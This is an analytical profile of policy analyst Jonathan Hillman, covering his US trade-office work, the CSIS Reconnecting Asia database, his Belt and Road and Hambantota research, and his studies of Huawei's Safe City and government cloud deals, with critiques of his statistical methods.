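# Jonathan E. Hillman: career and work, from US trade policy to the Reconnecting Asia Project

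## Who is Jonathan Hillman, and what did he do before joining CSIS?

Jonathan E. Hillman is an American policy analyst who works on geoeconomics, or how governments use trade, investment, infrastructure and technology to gain power or security. He is senior fellow for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation. His two books, *The Emperor's New Road* (Yale University Press, 2020) and *The Digital Silk Road* (HarperCollins, 2021), deal with the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), the programme of overseas construction and lending that China announced in 2013.

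Hillman has moved between government and think tanks for more than a decade. The outline below comes from his Council on Foreign Relations staff biography, *Jonathan E. Hillman*, which is the fullest dated record.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) | Directed research and writing on trade and investment policy |
| 2016–2022 | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank | Director of the Reconnecting Asia Project, a database of infrastructure projects in Eurasia |
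| 2022–2023 | State Department | Member of the secretary's policy planning staff |
| 2023–2024 | Commerce Department | Adviser to the secretary |
| Now | CFR | Senior fellow for geoeconomics |

The biography gives no start date for his post at the Council on Foreign Relations. He was still publishing there in November 2026, when it listed his article on the US government's investments, dated the 13th. He is also a captain in the US Army Reserve.

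### Education and early posts

At Brown University, Hillman was elected to Phi Beta Kappa, the US honour society for the liberal arts and sciences, and won the Garrison Prize for the best thesis in international relations. He also graduated from the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school, where he was a presidential scholar. His published biographies don't include the title or subject of his thesis, or any article he wrote before 2014.

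Hillman held three research posts in the same early period. He was a Fulbright scholar in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic on China's western border, under the US government's academic exchange programme. He worked at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, the Kennedy School's centre for security research. At CFR, his current employer, he was a researcher for Leslie Gelb, by then its president emeritus. Gelb was a former *New York Times* columnist and correspondent who had also held senior jobs in the State and Defense Departments, according to the Daily Beast's *Leslie H. Gelb*.

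The biographies do not date these posts, so their order is uncertain. They also do not give the topic of his Fulbright research. Nothing on the public record shows that his later interest in Eurasian railways came from a stay in Central Asia.

### The job at the trade office

USTR negotiates trade agreements for the United States and coordinates trade policy across the government. Its head, the trade representative, has cabinet rank. Michael Froman held the post during Hillman's time there. He is now president of CFR, where Hillman also works.

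At USTR, Hillman directed the research and writing of speeches, essays, reports and other material explaining US trade and investment policy. USTR listed "Effectively Communicate Trade's Benefits" among its five goals for fiscal year 2016, alongside opening foreign markets and enforcing US rights. The administration needed votes in Congress for its trade agreements, and many members and their constituents doubted that trade had benefited them.

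The most specific account of his output comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body created by Congress. In its biography of Hillman for a 2018 hearing, the commission credited him with contributions to the 2015 National Security Strategy, the President's Trade Agenda and numerous congressional testimonies. Those contributions could have been anything from drafting a chapter to checking a figure. The texts went out under the name of the president, the office or the official testifying, and no passage in them can be attributed to Hillman. But they are still good evidence of the argument he was helping to make.

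His rank is less clear. The commission introduced him in 2018 as a former "policy adviser" at USTR and kept that title in a later biography. ChinaFile (2019), an online magazine about China, used it too. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) now describes him as a former "senior advisor to three U.S. cabinet officials", without naming them. A bookseller's author note, AbeBooks' *Jonathan E Hillman*, lists them as the secretary of state, the secretary of commerce and the trade representative. The note is a weak source, but it is probably right, since the CFR biography mentions only three government posts.

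Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone with the title of policy adviser may well have advised the trade representative in person. But "policy adviser", the lower title, is the safer description of the USTR job. It appears in the biographies written closer to the time, and CFR's biography leaves out at least one other promotion. CFR lists Hillman as a senior fellow at CSIS from 2016 to 2022, whereas the commission's 2018 biography lists him as a fellow. The agreement among the older biographies is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because they share whole sentences almost word for word and probably go back to a single text.

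### The case for trade in 2015

The president sends the trade agenda to Congress each year. USTR drafts most of it and consults other agencies, according to Law360's *Obama's Trade Plan* (2015). *Obama's Trade Plan* dates that year's agenda to 4 March 2015, well within Hillman's time at USTR.

USTR's *The President's 2015 Trade Policy Agenda* (2015) argues that American exporters would gain the most from new trade agreements, because these would cut foreign barriers much more than American ones. The United States already had very low barriers, with an average tariff under 1.5 percent, so imports would keep arriving whether or not it signed new agreements. Many other countries protected their markets with high tariffs, subsidies and discriminatory rules. USTR put US exports in 2014 at a record $2.35 trillion and said they supported more than 11 million jobs, which paid up to 18 percent more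 than jobs unrelated to exports.

To show that trade agreements worked, USTR compared export growth over five years. Goods exports to countries that had a free trade agreement with the United States rose by more than 64 percent, against about 45 percent for other countries. This comparison is suggestive at best. The five years begin near the bottom of the 2009 recession, which inflates all the growth rates. Canada and Mexico, whose factories share supply chains with American ones, also account for a large share of exports to the first group and would have recovered along with the US economy in any case. The jobs figure counts work that depends on exports but leaves out work lost to imports. USTR did acknowledge that globalisation and automation had pushed down wages, and called the public's unease legitimate, but said the United States could only shape globalisation, not reverse it.

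The centrepiece was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States was then negotiating with 11 other Pacific countries, including Canada, Mexico and Vietnam but not China. Besides lowering tariffs, the TPP was to set common rules on labour, the environment, intellectual property, the internet and the conduct of state-owned companies. USTR contrasted its labour rules with those of the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, which had put workers' rights in a side agreement with almost no means of enforcement. The TPP would include them in the main text and allow trade sanctions against countries that broke them. USTR was also negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership with the European Union. It said the two agreements would put the United States at the centre of a trade zone covering nearly two-thirds of the world economy.

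A second argument, more relevant to what Hillman did next, was that trade increased American power. Trade strengthened the economy that paid for the country's military and diplomacy, and the economic weight it created was itself a source of influence. Agreements also tied allies closer together. A year after Russia annexed Crimea, USTR presented the European negotiations as a reassurance at a time of "geopolitical uncertainty on the periphery of Europe". It presented the TPP as proof that the United States would remain a Pacific power.

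USTR warned that if Congress rejected the agenda, other governments would sign their own deals, win better access to the fastest-growing markets and write rules with weaker protection for workers, inventors and an open internet. It wanted access to Asia's middle class, which it put at 525 million consumers and expected to reach 3.2 billion by 2030. The agenda's passage on the consequences of inaction refers only to "other countries", but President Obama named China once the text of the TPP was public. He said that if the agreement failed, China would fill the void and America's competitors would make rules that were not to America's advantage.

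The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2015), published a month before the trade agenda, made the same argument in terms of defence and diplomacy. In his covering letter, Obama described growing economic strength as "the foundation of our national security" and a critical source of influence abroad. The strategy lists four enduring national interests, including the physical security of the country and its allies and a strong US economy in an open international economic system. Obama's letter presents the TPP as part of the "rebalance" to Asia, the administration's shift of attention towards the Pacific. He put the region covered by the agreement at more than 40 percent of world trade, while USTR put it at nearly 40 percent of the world economy.

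In the same letter, Obama called the scope of cooperation with China unprecedented, but said that the United States remained alert to China's military modernisation and rejected intimidation in territorial disputes. This was very different from the language of economic rivalry that both parties in Washington would adopt within a few years.

Testimony to Congress covered the economic half of the message. Froman (2015), in *Written Statement*, told the Senate Finance Committee that January that USTR's work to open markets and level the playing field served the administration's goals of jobs, growth and a stronger middle class. This is the kind of text the office produced, but nothing connects Hillman to it in particular.

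Much of the foreign policy establishment accepted the argument about power, including the head of Hillman's next employer. In the White House's *Why President Obama's Trade Deal Matters to US National Security* (2016), a collection of endorsements from that May, CSIS president John Hamre called the TPP the "single best assurance" that the United States would lead a coalition behind a rules-based order in Asia. Voters found the argument much less persuasive. The 12 governments signed the agreement in February 2016, but Congress never voted on it, and President Trump withdrew from it in January 2017, after Hillman had left USTR. US policy has since moved far from the 2015 agenda, in which low American tariffs were a point of pride. *Evaluating Trump's Trade Policy on Trump's Criteria* (Froman, 2026) quotes the current trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who expects 2025 to be remembered as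 "the year of the tariff".

### What the Belt and Road Initiative is

While USTR was offering Asia a set of trade rules, China was offering construction through the BRI. President Xi Jinping announced the overland route across Eurasia, the "Silk Road Economic Belt," in Kazakhstan in September 2013, and the sea route, the "21st Century Maritime Silk Road," in Indonesia that October. The names confuse many newcomers because the "road" is the sea route.

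The Congressional Research Service's *China's One Belt, One Road Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes how the programme grew. In 2015 China's leaders changed its English name to the Belt and Road Initiative but kept the Chinese name, which means "One Belt, One Road". The Communist Party wrote the programme into its charter in 2017. Beijing also added a Polar Silk Road for Arctic shipping, a Digital Silk Road for communications technology and a Green Silk Road for renewable energy. CSIS, introducing Hillman's *The Emperor's New Road*, put China's promised spending at more than a trillion dollars and the number of participating countries at over 130.

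A typical project is a port, railway, power plant or telecommunications network. Chinese state banks supply much of the money, and a small number of large state-owned companies do most of the building. The Congressional Research Service notes that the loans typically carry market interest rates and that borrowers often pledge collateral such as minerals or lease rights, so the loans are seldom aid in the usual sense. The Chinese government also absorbs much of the risk for its companies, which sets the projects apart from ordinary commerce. The service's analysts list several motives: new markets for Chinese goods, access to energy and minerals, work for Chinese labourers, development of China's poorer interior and an outlet for industries that can produce more than the country needs.

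China has never published criteria for what counts as a BRI project. Some projects are formally tied to the programme and others only loosely, and China was building infrastructure abroad well before 2013. Hillman described the BRI to The Wire China (2021) as a "loose concept that has been steadily expanded", and thought this helped Beijing because it could fit almost anything under the label as its needs changed. He added that there are no criteria for certifying a project as part of the Digital Silk Road either.

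This makes the programme very hard to measure. Many research groups instead track all of China's overseas lending and construction, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that total is much larger. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, estimates that China's overseas lending portfolio stood at $2.1 trillion in 2023. Only about a fifth of it was for infrastructure, and less than a quarter of the lending was for low- and lower-middle-income countries. A total for Chinese lending abroad can therefore be several times larger than the amount lent for ports, roads and power plants in the developing world. The programme was three years old when Hillman joined CSIS in 2016, and estimates of its size varied by source.

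## What did the Reconnecting Asia Project measure, and what did Hillman conclude about the Belt and Road?

Hillman's team at CSIS recorded individual pieces of infrastructure across Eurasia, regardless of who paid for them, and then identified the ones with Chinese funding. This let them avoid deciding which projects belong to the BRI. In Hillman's early work, a "BRI-related project" is any infrastructure project with Chinese funding. This approach is a sensible starting point, as long as readers do not treat the resulting figures as a count of the BRI itself.

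### Building the database

The project began with a grant from the Brzezinski Institute on Geostrategy, a part of CSIS, according to CSIS's *About*. Hillman said in his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in January 2018, CSIS's *China's Belt and Road Initiative*, that the team had been tracking projects for three years, so the work probably started about a year before he arrived.

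At the time of the testimony, the database held just over 2,200 transport projects: roads, railways, seaports and dry ports (inland cargo terminals). By December 2020 it held more than 14,000 projects, according to CSIS's *Reconnecting Asia Project Database* (2020). CSIS had added power plants, transmission lines and pipelines in the meantime, so the increase does not measure growth in construction.

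CSIS's *Methodology* describes three stages of work. Researchers first collected public documents in English and other languages, such as project contracts and the records of government agencies and development banks. They also used data from partners, including the research firm Fitch Solutions, which sent quarterly updates. Next, they resolved contradictions by trusting a project's funder first, then the agency carrying it out, and then everyone else. Finally, they mapped the projects with the help of satellite images. If they knew only the two ends of a road or railway, they drew a straight line between them.

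Each project also had one of six status levels, from "announced" to "completed" or "cancelled", unless its status was unknown. The researchers' rule was to trust the funder first, but Chinese state banks publish little, so for Chinese projects the researchers probably had to rely more often on contractors, host governments and the press.

CSIS stopped updating the project in June 2022, the year Hillman moved to the State Department. The database covers projects active between 2006 and 2021, and CSIS calls it "non-exhaustive".

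### Who gets the work on Chinese projects?

The best-known numbers in the 2018 testimony compare the contractors on Chinese-funded projects with those on projects funded by multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, which many governments own jointly.

| Source of funding | Chinese contractors | Local contractors | Other foreign contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
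| China | 89% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Multilateral development banks | 29% | 40.8% | 30.2% |

Hillman concluded that Chinese-funded projects, where 89 percent of contractors were Chinese, were less open to local and international companies. The difference is too large to dismiss, but its cause is less clear. Chinese lenders often tie their loans to Chinese builders, but Hillman acknowledged that those builders are also very competitive. They made up 29 percent of contractors even on multilaterally funded projects, where companies from many countries can usually bid. Some of the Chinese contractors on Chinese-funded projects would therefore have won their contracts in an open competition too.

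The remaining 60 points would be a fair estimate of the effect of Chinese funding only if the two groups of projects were otherwise alike, and they may well differ in country, size and type. The percentages also count companies, not the value of their contracts, so a local firm that paves a short stretch of road counts as much as the Chinese company building the whole highway. They don't measure local employment, since a Chinese contractor can hire local workers. At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Belt and Road Initiative* (2018), the commission's chairman, Robin Cleveland, asked Hillman for a breakdown of what he had compared, and Hillman agreed to provide more detail.

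Hillman's findings on transparency were more tentative. His team scored each project's page by how much of the expected information it contained, expecting less for early-stage projects. Chinese and multilateral projects both scored in the low to mid 80s out of 100. Hillman pointed out that these scores left out projects nobody could find, so he also looked at projects' status. About 7 percent of the multilateral projects were at the "announced" stage, compared with none of those funded by the China Development Bank, a state lender. He took this as a sign that Chinese projects become public late, after the best time for outside companies to bid.

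That is plausible, but the testimony gives no count of the China Development Bank's projects. If 7 percent of them were at the first stage, a sample of 20 would contain none at that stage about 23 percent of the time, and a sample of 40 about 5 percent of the time.

In his testimony, Hillman also still supported much of the 2015 trade agenda. He told the commission that leaving the TPP was an example of American neglect in Asia. He argued that warnings about Chinese loans would not persuade a leader who could start building a new port tomorrow, so the United States had to help offer better financing.

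### The corridor study

Later that year Hillman used the database to test how much control Beijing had over the programme. Chinese officials had said the BRI would run along six economic corridors across Eurasia, and Xi endorsed that goal in May 2017. Hillman reasoned that if Beijing was steering the construction, countries on the corridors should have more Chinese-funded projects than similar countries elsewhere. He published the results in September 2018 in CSIS's *China's Belt and Road Is Full Of Holes*. Maesea McCalpin managed the study's data collection, and Benjamin Silliman did much of the statistical work.

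The team started with about 380 Chinese-funded projects and dropped those with too little information, leaving 173 projects in 45 countries, all begun between 2013 and 2017. China had never published exact routes for the corridors, so the team used official maps and statements to determine which countries each one crossed. They then used linear regressions to estimate how the number of projects in a country varied with one factor while holding others constant. They had also tried total funding as the outcome, but could not confirm the amounts for several projects. They controlled for GDP, GDP per person, land area, population, distance from China, quality of governance and whether the country had a coast.

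Of the six corridors, only the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor had a statistically significant link with more projects, meaning a link stronger than chance would usually produce. Hillman called this an "easy" test because his choices favoured the corridors. He counted every project in a corridor country as part of the corridor, however far away it was. He also left out Africa, Latin America and maritime countries such as Indonesia and Sri Lanka, where Chinese companies were building a lot outside the corridors.

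Hillman summarized the result as showing that Chinese investment was "just as likely to go outside those corridors as within them". The statistics do not support a claim that strong, because a study this small can easily miss a real effect. If all six corridors and at least seven controls went into one regression, the team was estimating at least 14 numbers, including the baseline, from 45 countries. The average country had fewer than four projects, so one or two more would be a large increase. A corridor could have had that effect without it being statistically significant.

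Controlling for distance and land area makes this even harder. Corridors starting in China pass through its neighbours and through large countries such as Russia, so corridor membership overlaps with both controls. With so few countries, a regression cannot separate these influences well.

Using whole countries also makes the test harder to pass than Hillman suggested. If China built five projects in each of two countries, the regression would treat the countries as equal even if all five projects in one of them lay along a planned railway. More than half of the original projects are missing. If the least transparent ones were concentrated in corridor countries, dropping them would have hidden the pattern the team was looking for.

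The one positive result is also limited, because Pakistan is the only country on its corridor besides China. It shows that Pakistan had more projects than its size, wealth and location would predict, but it cannot show that corridors in general attract construction.

Hillman acknowledged several limits to the study. He wanted more precise routes and more projects with usable information, and he described the study as a report card on one aspect of the BRI, five years into an effort meant to last decades. He accepted that the regressions could not explain why practice differed from the plan. China might have had a private plan, although he saw no sign of one in the data. The projects might also have followed demand from the host countries, as the economist David Dollar had found for earlier Chinese aid.

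Hillman's preferred explanation was that interest groups inside and outside China were bending the programme to their own ends. His best evidence, which came from outside the regressions, was the competition between Chinese provinces over freight trains to Europe. Between 2011 and 2016, the provinces spent more than $300 million subsidising these trains, and they undercut each other to win traffic. Each province gave its service its own name until the national railway company imposed a single brand in 2016. Hillman also argued that state construction companies had too much spare capacity to turn down work outside the corridors. Abroad, Beijing had to deal with governments that had their own plans, including seven on the route through Central and West Asia.

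China still presents the corridors as a success. In November 2026, the think tank of Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that a framework of six corridors, along with other routes and ports, "has largely taken shape" (*Think tank report highlights Belt and Road role in open world economy*, 2026). Of the four signature projects it named, one is the rail service between China and Europe, but the other three are in Indonesia, Kenya and Peru, outside the area Hillman studied.

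### *The Emperor's New Road*

Hillman developed the argument about control in *The Emperor's New Road*, published in September 2020. The book combines history with accounts of his visits to Chinese projects, moving from Central Asia and Russia through Europe, Southeast Asia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to East Africa. He compares the BRI with three projects completed in 1869: the Suez Canal, the first American transcontinental railway and a British telegraph line to India. All three served the ambitions of a rising power, but the builders did not always profit. The canal, for example, left Egypt heavily in debt and mostly helped British trade.

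Hillman sees the BRI as imperial in character because China is using technology similar to that of earlier empires, often in the same places, and has similar advantages over weaker partners. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jonathan Hillman* (2021), he added that China's approach is more gradual and more economic than theirs, and that it faces international law, established standards and a watchful press. China also needs to be invited in, and Hillman told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that Beijing was "kind of a vampire at the door". The book is therefore less about China's domination than about "its education as a rising power".

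In the 2021 interview, Hillman said that one of three common misconceptions about the BRI concerned its size, which analysts inflate by counting announcements as finished projects and including work that began before 2013. His own estimates varied widely. In January 2018 he told the commission that Chinese investment could approach $4 trillion, but in the corridor study that September he put it at close to $1 trillion.

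In Hillman's account, Beijing also manages the programme less closely than is often assumed. State-owned companies often have more staff and expertise on the ground than the officials meant to supervise them. The companies answer to the state but also pursue their own interests.

The last is the belief that a project with poor commercial prospects must have a hidden strategic purpose, or that "every white elephant is actually a trojan horse". Hillman objects that this makes China impossible to beat, because even an empty port counts as a secret success. Bad projects have simpler explanations. A politician wants something to open before an election, a construction company wants work, and a bank lends without checking the numbers. By the time the loan comes due, someone else is in office. Hillman described one stretch of this lending as "chaotic, not strategic".

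This is a good argument against assuming a plan, but the results could still be harmful. A government can find a military use for a port that a construction company built for profit. Hillman allows for this. He told China Leadership Monitor that China's growing presence in shipping and ports, its access to natural resources and its digital networks could matter more than the railways. He was less impressed by the overland routes, noting at the 2018 hearing that even optimistic forecasts put rail's share of trade between China and Europe at only 2.5 percent a decade later, up from 1.25 percent.

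Most reviewers liked the book. The *South China Morning Post* gave it four and a half stars out of five and concluded that there was "little to fear" from China's expansion, a stronger conclusion than Hillman's own. The *New York Journal of Books* recommended it as a supplement to international relations textbooks. Juliet Lu, who researches Chinese agribusiness in Laos, praised its attention to host countries in her review for the Oxus Society. But she thought the title was misleading, because the emperor in Andersen's story has no clothes at all, while Hillman describes a programme that is real and important, if disorderly.

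Laleh Khalili made the sharpest criticism, in a review of Hillman for the *London Review of Books*. She found the tone similar to a travel guide's, with its missed trains and difficult border guards. More seriously, she argued that Hillman treats the United States as a well-meaning bystander. He leaves out the military "pivot to Asia" under Obama, which she regards as one of the causes of the BRI. This is a strong objection, especially since Hillman worked for the administration that carried out the pivot. But his account of the corruption and poor returns of the transcontinental railway is unflattering to the United States.

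Khalili also thought Hillman blamed local politicians too readily. On the Greek port of Piraeus, now under Chinese control, she faulted him for not explaining that Greece's European creditors had forced the government to privatise state companies. This is a significant omission in a book about how China acquires infrastructure, because European policy gave China the opportunity in that case.

### Sri Lanka's port and the "debt trap"

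Khalili also criticized Hillman's account of Hambantota, a port in southern Sri Lanka that has become the standard example of "debt-trap diplomacy", the theory that China lends more than a country can repay and then takes strategic assets instead of the money. Nadège Rolland, who testified alongside Hillman in 2018, described such seizures as one way for China to get a return on its loans.

Hillman accepted part of this story. In a 2018 article for CSIS, he wrote that Sri Lanka could not repay its loans and so gave China a controlling stake in the port and a 99-year lease. The stake was 70 percent, and Sri Lanka handed over the port in December 2017. The first phase of construction had relied on a Chinese loan of $307 million at 6.3 percent interest, when development banks typically charged 2 or 3 percent. Only 175 cargo ships called at the port in 2017.

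But he placed most of the blame on Sri Lanka. Its government had planned the port since at least 2002, and President Mahinda Rajapaksa wanted it for his home district even though the main port at Colombo still had spare capacity and room to expand. In the book, Hillman argued that the debt-trap story "minimizes Sri Lanka's agency".

Later research contradicts his account of the handover. Chatham House, a London think tank, found that China forgave no debt and that the port's ownership did not change. A Chinese state-owned company paid to lease the port, and Sri Lanka used the money to repay Western creditors, while its debt to China remained. Barry Sautman and Yan Hairong, writing for HKUST IEMS, a research institute in Hong Kong, found that Sri Lanka's heaviest burden was expensive commercial borrowing, mainly from Western banks and bondholders, and that the government offered the port to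 India and Japan before it lobbied for a Chinese operator. Khalili put Sri Lanka's total debt in 2016 at $65 billion, including $8 billion owed to China.

These accounts are not fully independent, since Chatham House cites Sautman and Yan, but they describe a payment for a lease, whereas Hillman's 2018 version described an exchange of debt for equity. He was wrong about how the deal worked, though his critics' evidence strengthens his larger point that Sri Lankan leaders made the important decisions.

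After the book, Hillman returned to the port in CSIS's *The Secret History of Hambantota*. Through a Canadian freedom-of-information request, he obtained a 2003 feasibility study by SNC-Lavalin, a Montreal engineering company that he had mistakenly called French in 2018. The company hoped to build the port itself, but only one of the study's nine scenarios produced reasonable returns, even on the assumption that Colombo's port expansion would be postponed. Sri Lanka turned the project down.

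In Hillman's account, China then became a major lender and Rajapaksa came to power. Rajapaksa's government spent less than $6,000 on a feasibility study for a nearby airport, which now stands almost empty, and more than $80,000 on a ceremony to open the port on his birthday. This is the strongest part of Hillman's work on Sri Lanka because it rests on documents that few others had seen. It explains why the port exists but does not settle the dispute over the lease. Hillman responded to the argument that China held only a small share of Sri Lanka's debt by saying that Chinese contracts often include secrecy clauses and special claims on collateral. That may be true, but it does not show that debt to China forced the handover.

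### The BRI since "peak BRI"

Hillman told China Leadership Monitor in 2021 that the BRI had probably peaked in 2016 and 2017 and would be smaller from then on. The broadest recent figures suggest otherwise. *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2025* (Nedopil, 2026) reports a record $213.5 billion in construction contracts and investments for 2025. *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1* (Nedopil, 2026) reports another $126.4 billion for the first half of 2026, the most for any first half-year, bringing the total since 2013 to $1.539 trillion.

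Christoph Nedopil, an economist who tracks the programme, counts all sizeable Chinese deals in the 150 countries that have signed BRI agreements with China, including factories, mines and other private ventures that Hillman's database never covered. Private companies accounted for 48 percent of the total in the first half of 2026, up from 13 percent in 2020. Nedopil's figures record signed contracts and announced investments, which may never turn into finished projects. He counted $49.8 billion of investment for the half-year, while China's commerce ministry reported $14.7 billion in partner countries for January to May.

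Hillman's forecast looks more accurate for transport, the kind of project he had in mind. Transport's share of the total fell from 28 percent in 2018 to 6.2 percent in 2025, as Chinese companies moved into energy, metals and technology. It rose to 14.4 percent in the first half of 2026, helped by an $8 billion railway contract in the United Arab Emirates. In Pakistan, the one place where Hillman had found a corridor effect, Chinese activity fell by 77 percent in 2025, and Nedopil recorded no new deals there in the first half of 2026.

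## Why did he turn to digital networks and exported surveillance technology?

When Hillman visited the Greek port of Piraeus, he paid far more attention to the ships and containers than to the port's computer network, which the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had overhauled. In *Jonathan Hillman on the Digital Silk Road’s Increasing Importance* (Chater, 2021), an interview for The Wire China, he used the visit to explain his change of subject. He said digital infrastructure had been part of China's projects all along, and "I just wasn't paying enough attention to it". While finishing *The Emperor's New Road*, he came to think that the Digital Silk Road might matter more than the rest of the Belt and Road Initiative.

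He also thought the market had changed. Chinese activity abroad had fallen sharply in 2019, and after the pandemic many governments could not afford to borrow for large railways and power plants. Digital projects often cost less and attract less notice, and lockdowns had shown how much a country loses without good internet access. But Hillman told Chater that transport and energy were still the BRI's two largest sectors. His claim that the Digital Silk Road had become more important than the original BRI was a judgement about influence, and spending figures did not support it.

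### From prize proposal to book

Hillman had chosen the subject before the pandemic began. In December 2019, nine months before his first book came out, his proposal "The Sinolarity" won the Bracken Bower Prize, which the *Financial Times* and McKinsey award for the best business book proposal by an author under 35. According to McKinsey's *“Invisible Women” wins the 2019 Business Book of the Year Award* (2019), the judges found it a "thought-provoking and topical analysis" of the contest between the United States and China over technology and networks. The Bookseller (2019) put the prize at £15,000 and described the proposal as a guide to China's rise as a "network power". The proposal became *The Digital Silk Road*, published in October 2021.

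He had also been a finalist in 2015, while still at USTR, with "The Fog of More", a proposal about the value of strategically quitting jobs, investments and projects. The book apparently never appeared, although McKinsey's *Blazing a trail from prize to publication* (2016) reports that he had by then signed with a literary agency and sent a revised proposal to publishers.

The pandemic changed how he researched the second book. He had planned to visit more projects and to watch from a boat as a crew laid a subsea cable. Instead he interviewed people remotely and took online training courses from surveillance companies.

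### Huawei's Safe City agreements

Hillman's first dataset on the subject came out in 2019. He compiled it with Maesea McCalpin, who had managed the data for his corridor study, and they published the results in CSIS's *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”*. "Safe City" is Huawei's label for public-security systems such as camera networks, police command centres and face and licence-plate recognition. Hillman and McCalpin found 73 agreements in 52 countries.

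"Watching Huawei's 'Safe Cities'" counts contracts, memoranda of understanding and other collaborations if the agreement mentions a Safe City or includes at least one of the security products that Huawei lists under that name. It excludes public Wi-Fi, traffic management and similar "smart city" services unless they came with a security product. Its sources are in English and Chinese, run to September 2019, and include Huawei's own promotional material.

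Under these rules, the items on the list vary widely. One agreement might cover a whole country and another a single private development, and a memorandum may never lead to an installed camera. The list is also incomplete. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), cite a figure of 700 cities in more than 100 countries for Huawei's Safe City systems in 2019, about twice as many countries as Hillman and McCalpin found.

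Their best-known result is that 71 percent of the agreements were in countries that Freedom House, a US organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, had rated "partly free" or "not free" on average between 2009 and 2018. This is weaker evidence that Huawei sells mainly to repressive governments than it may seem, because 109 of the 195 countries in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2019*, or 56 percent, fall into those two groups.

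The table compares the 73 agreements with the number each group would have if agreements were spread in proportion to the number of countries.

| Freedom House rating | Share of all countries | Share of agreements | Agreements expected | Agreements found (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44% | 29% | 32 | 21 |
| Partly free | 30% | 44% | 22 | 32 |
| Not free | 26% | 27% | 19 | 20 |

This leaves about 11 of the 73 agreements to explain, ten of them in partly free countries. The least free countries signed almost exactly their proportional share. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 11, but the comparison is rough. It uses ratings for a single year, some countries signed several agreements, and it assumes that every country, from Iceland to Indonesia, was equally likely to be a customer.

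Income could explain much of the remaining gap. Middle-income countries also accounted for 71 percent of the agreements, and Hillman and McCalpin wrote that income appeared to predict adoption about as strongly as a country's freedom rating. Many partly free countries are also middle-income, with growing cities and limited budgets. The brief reports only percentages, which cannot separate the two influences. Hillman and McCalpin called the findings preliminary, asked for more research on why governments buy these systems, and pointed out that several Western countries had tried Huawei's products too.

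They were more sceptical of Huawei's promises. In one presentation, the company credited an unnamed "XX Safe City" with raising citizen satisfaction from 60.2 to 98.3 percent, but gave no source, place or date. They could check its claim about Kenya, where Huawei said crime in the areas its system covered fell by 46 percent in 2015, the year after installation in Nairobi and Mombasa. Kenya's National Police Service recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed.

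This is good evidence that Huawei exaggerated, although the areas with cameras may have done better than the two cities as a whole. It does not show that the cameras failed to reduce crime, because nobody knows what the crime rate would have been without them. People may also report more crimes when they expect the police to respond.

### Cloud services for governments

The second dataset, from 2021, covers less visible purchases. In CSIS's *Huawei’s Global Cloud Strategy*, Hillman and McCalpin identified 70 deals in 41 countries through April 2021. They counted announced, signed and completed deals for a foreign government or state-owned company to buy data centres, their components or "e-government" services from Huawei. Those services range from email and video conferencing to tax, health, election and national identity systems.

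Partly free and not free countries accounted for 77 percent of the deals, compared with 56 percent of the world's countries in 2019. That gap is larger than the one for Safe City agreements, and this time not free countries were over-represented too, with 34 percent of the deals and 26 percent of the world's countries. This may be partly because many rich democracies were restricting Huawei by then. Middle-income countries again accounted for more than 70 percent of the deals.

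Huawei combined equipment with services in 60 percent of the deals. Financing helps to explain the sales. Where Hillman and McCalpin could identify a lender or donor, it was nearly always Chinese. China paid for a data centre in the Serbian city of Kragujevac with a $2 million grant. Hillman told Chater that he would refuse a free data centre from another country, but could see why a government would find it hard to do the same.

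About 11 of the deals, or 16 percent, had run into security, operational or financial trouble. Papua New Guinea had two of the worst cases. A leaked assessment found systematically poor security at its $53 million data centre, which later fell into disrepair because planners had not budgeted properly for running it. The country had also hired Huawei in 2012 to build a national identity database, but by 2018 only a small fraction of citizens had registered. In Cabo Verde, well-known ransomware took government services offline for four days. State data centres in Ghana and Tanzania attracted too few users to cover their costs.

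It is hard to know whether 16 percent is high, because government computer projects go wrong in many countries and the study has no comparison group of deals with American or European suppliers. The true rate for Huawei could be higher, because governments seldom publicize failures and nearly half of the deals with known start dates were announced in 2018 or later, which left some of them little time to fail. Hillman and McCalpin acknowledged that Huawei was not solely to blame for the problems. Several of their examples are failures of budgeting or maintenance, for which the buyer shares responsibility.

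### The argument of *The Digital Silk Road*

Hillman's main argument in the book is that China has spent decades reducing its reliance on foreign technology, while other countries increasingly rely on China because its companies supply them with so much equipment.

Hillman partly blames Western companies and governments for the growth of Huawei and of China's surveillance system. They assumed in the 1990s that the internet would weaken the Communist Party, and they competed to sell China the equipment it used to build that system. Huawei paid Western consultants to teach it modern management. Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company that had expected to prosper in China, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Hillman writes that Huawei circled Nortel "first as a dove, then as a hawk, and finally as a vulture". American policy also accidentally opened markets for Huawei. The 2003 invasion of Iraq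 destroyed much of the country's telephone network, and in 2007 Huawei won a $275 million contract for wireless service there.

A month after publication, Hillman summarised the book for the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there. His written testimony, *Techno-Authoritarianism*, divides the competition into wireless networks, smart cities, the internet's backbone of cables and data centres, and satellites. Chinese suppliers had won customers in poorer countries by pricing wireless equipment 20 to 30 percent below their competitors', and Huawei had built an estimated 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. Operators often build 5G on top of 4G, so changing supplier later is expensive. Hillman warned that China could use its position to collect intelligence and, in a conflict, to cut off an opponent's communications.

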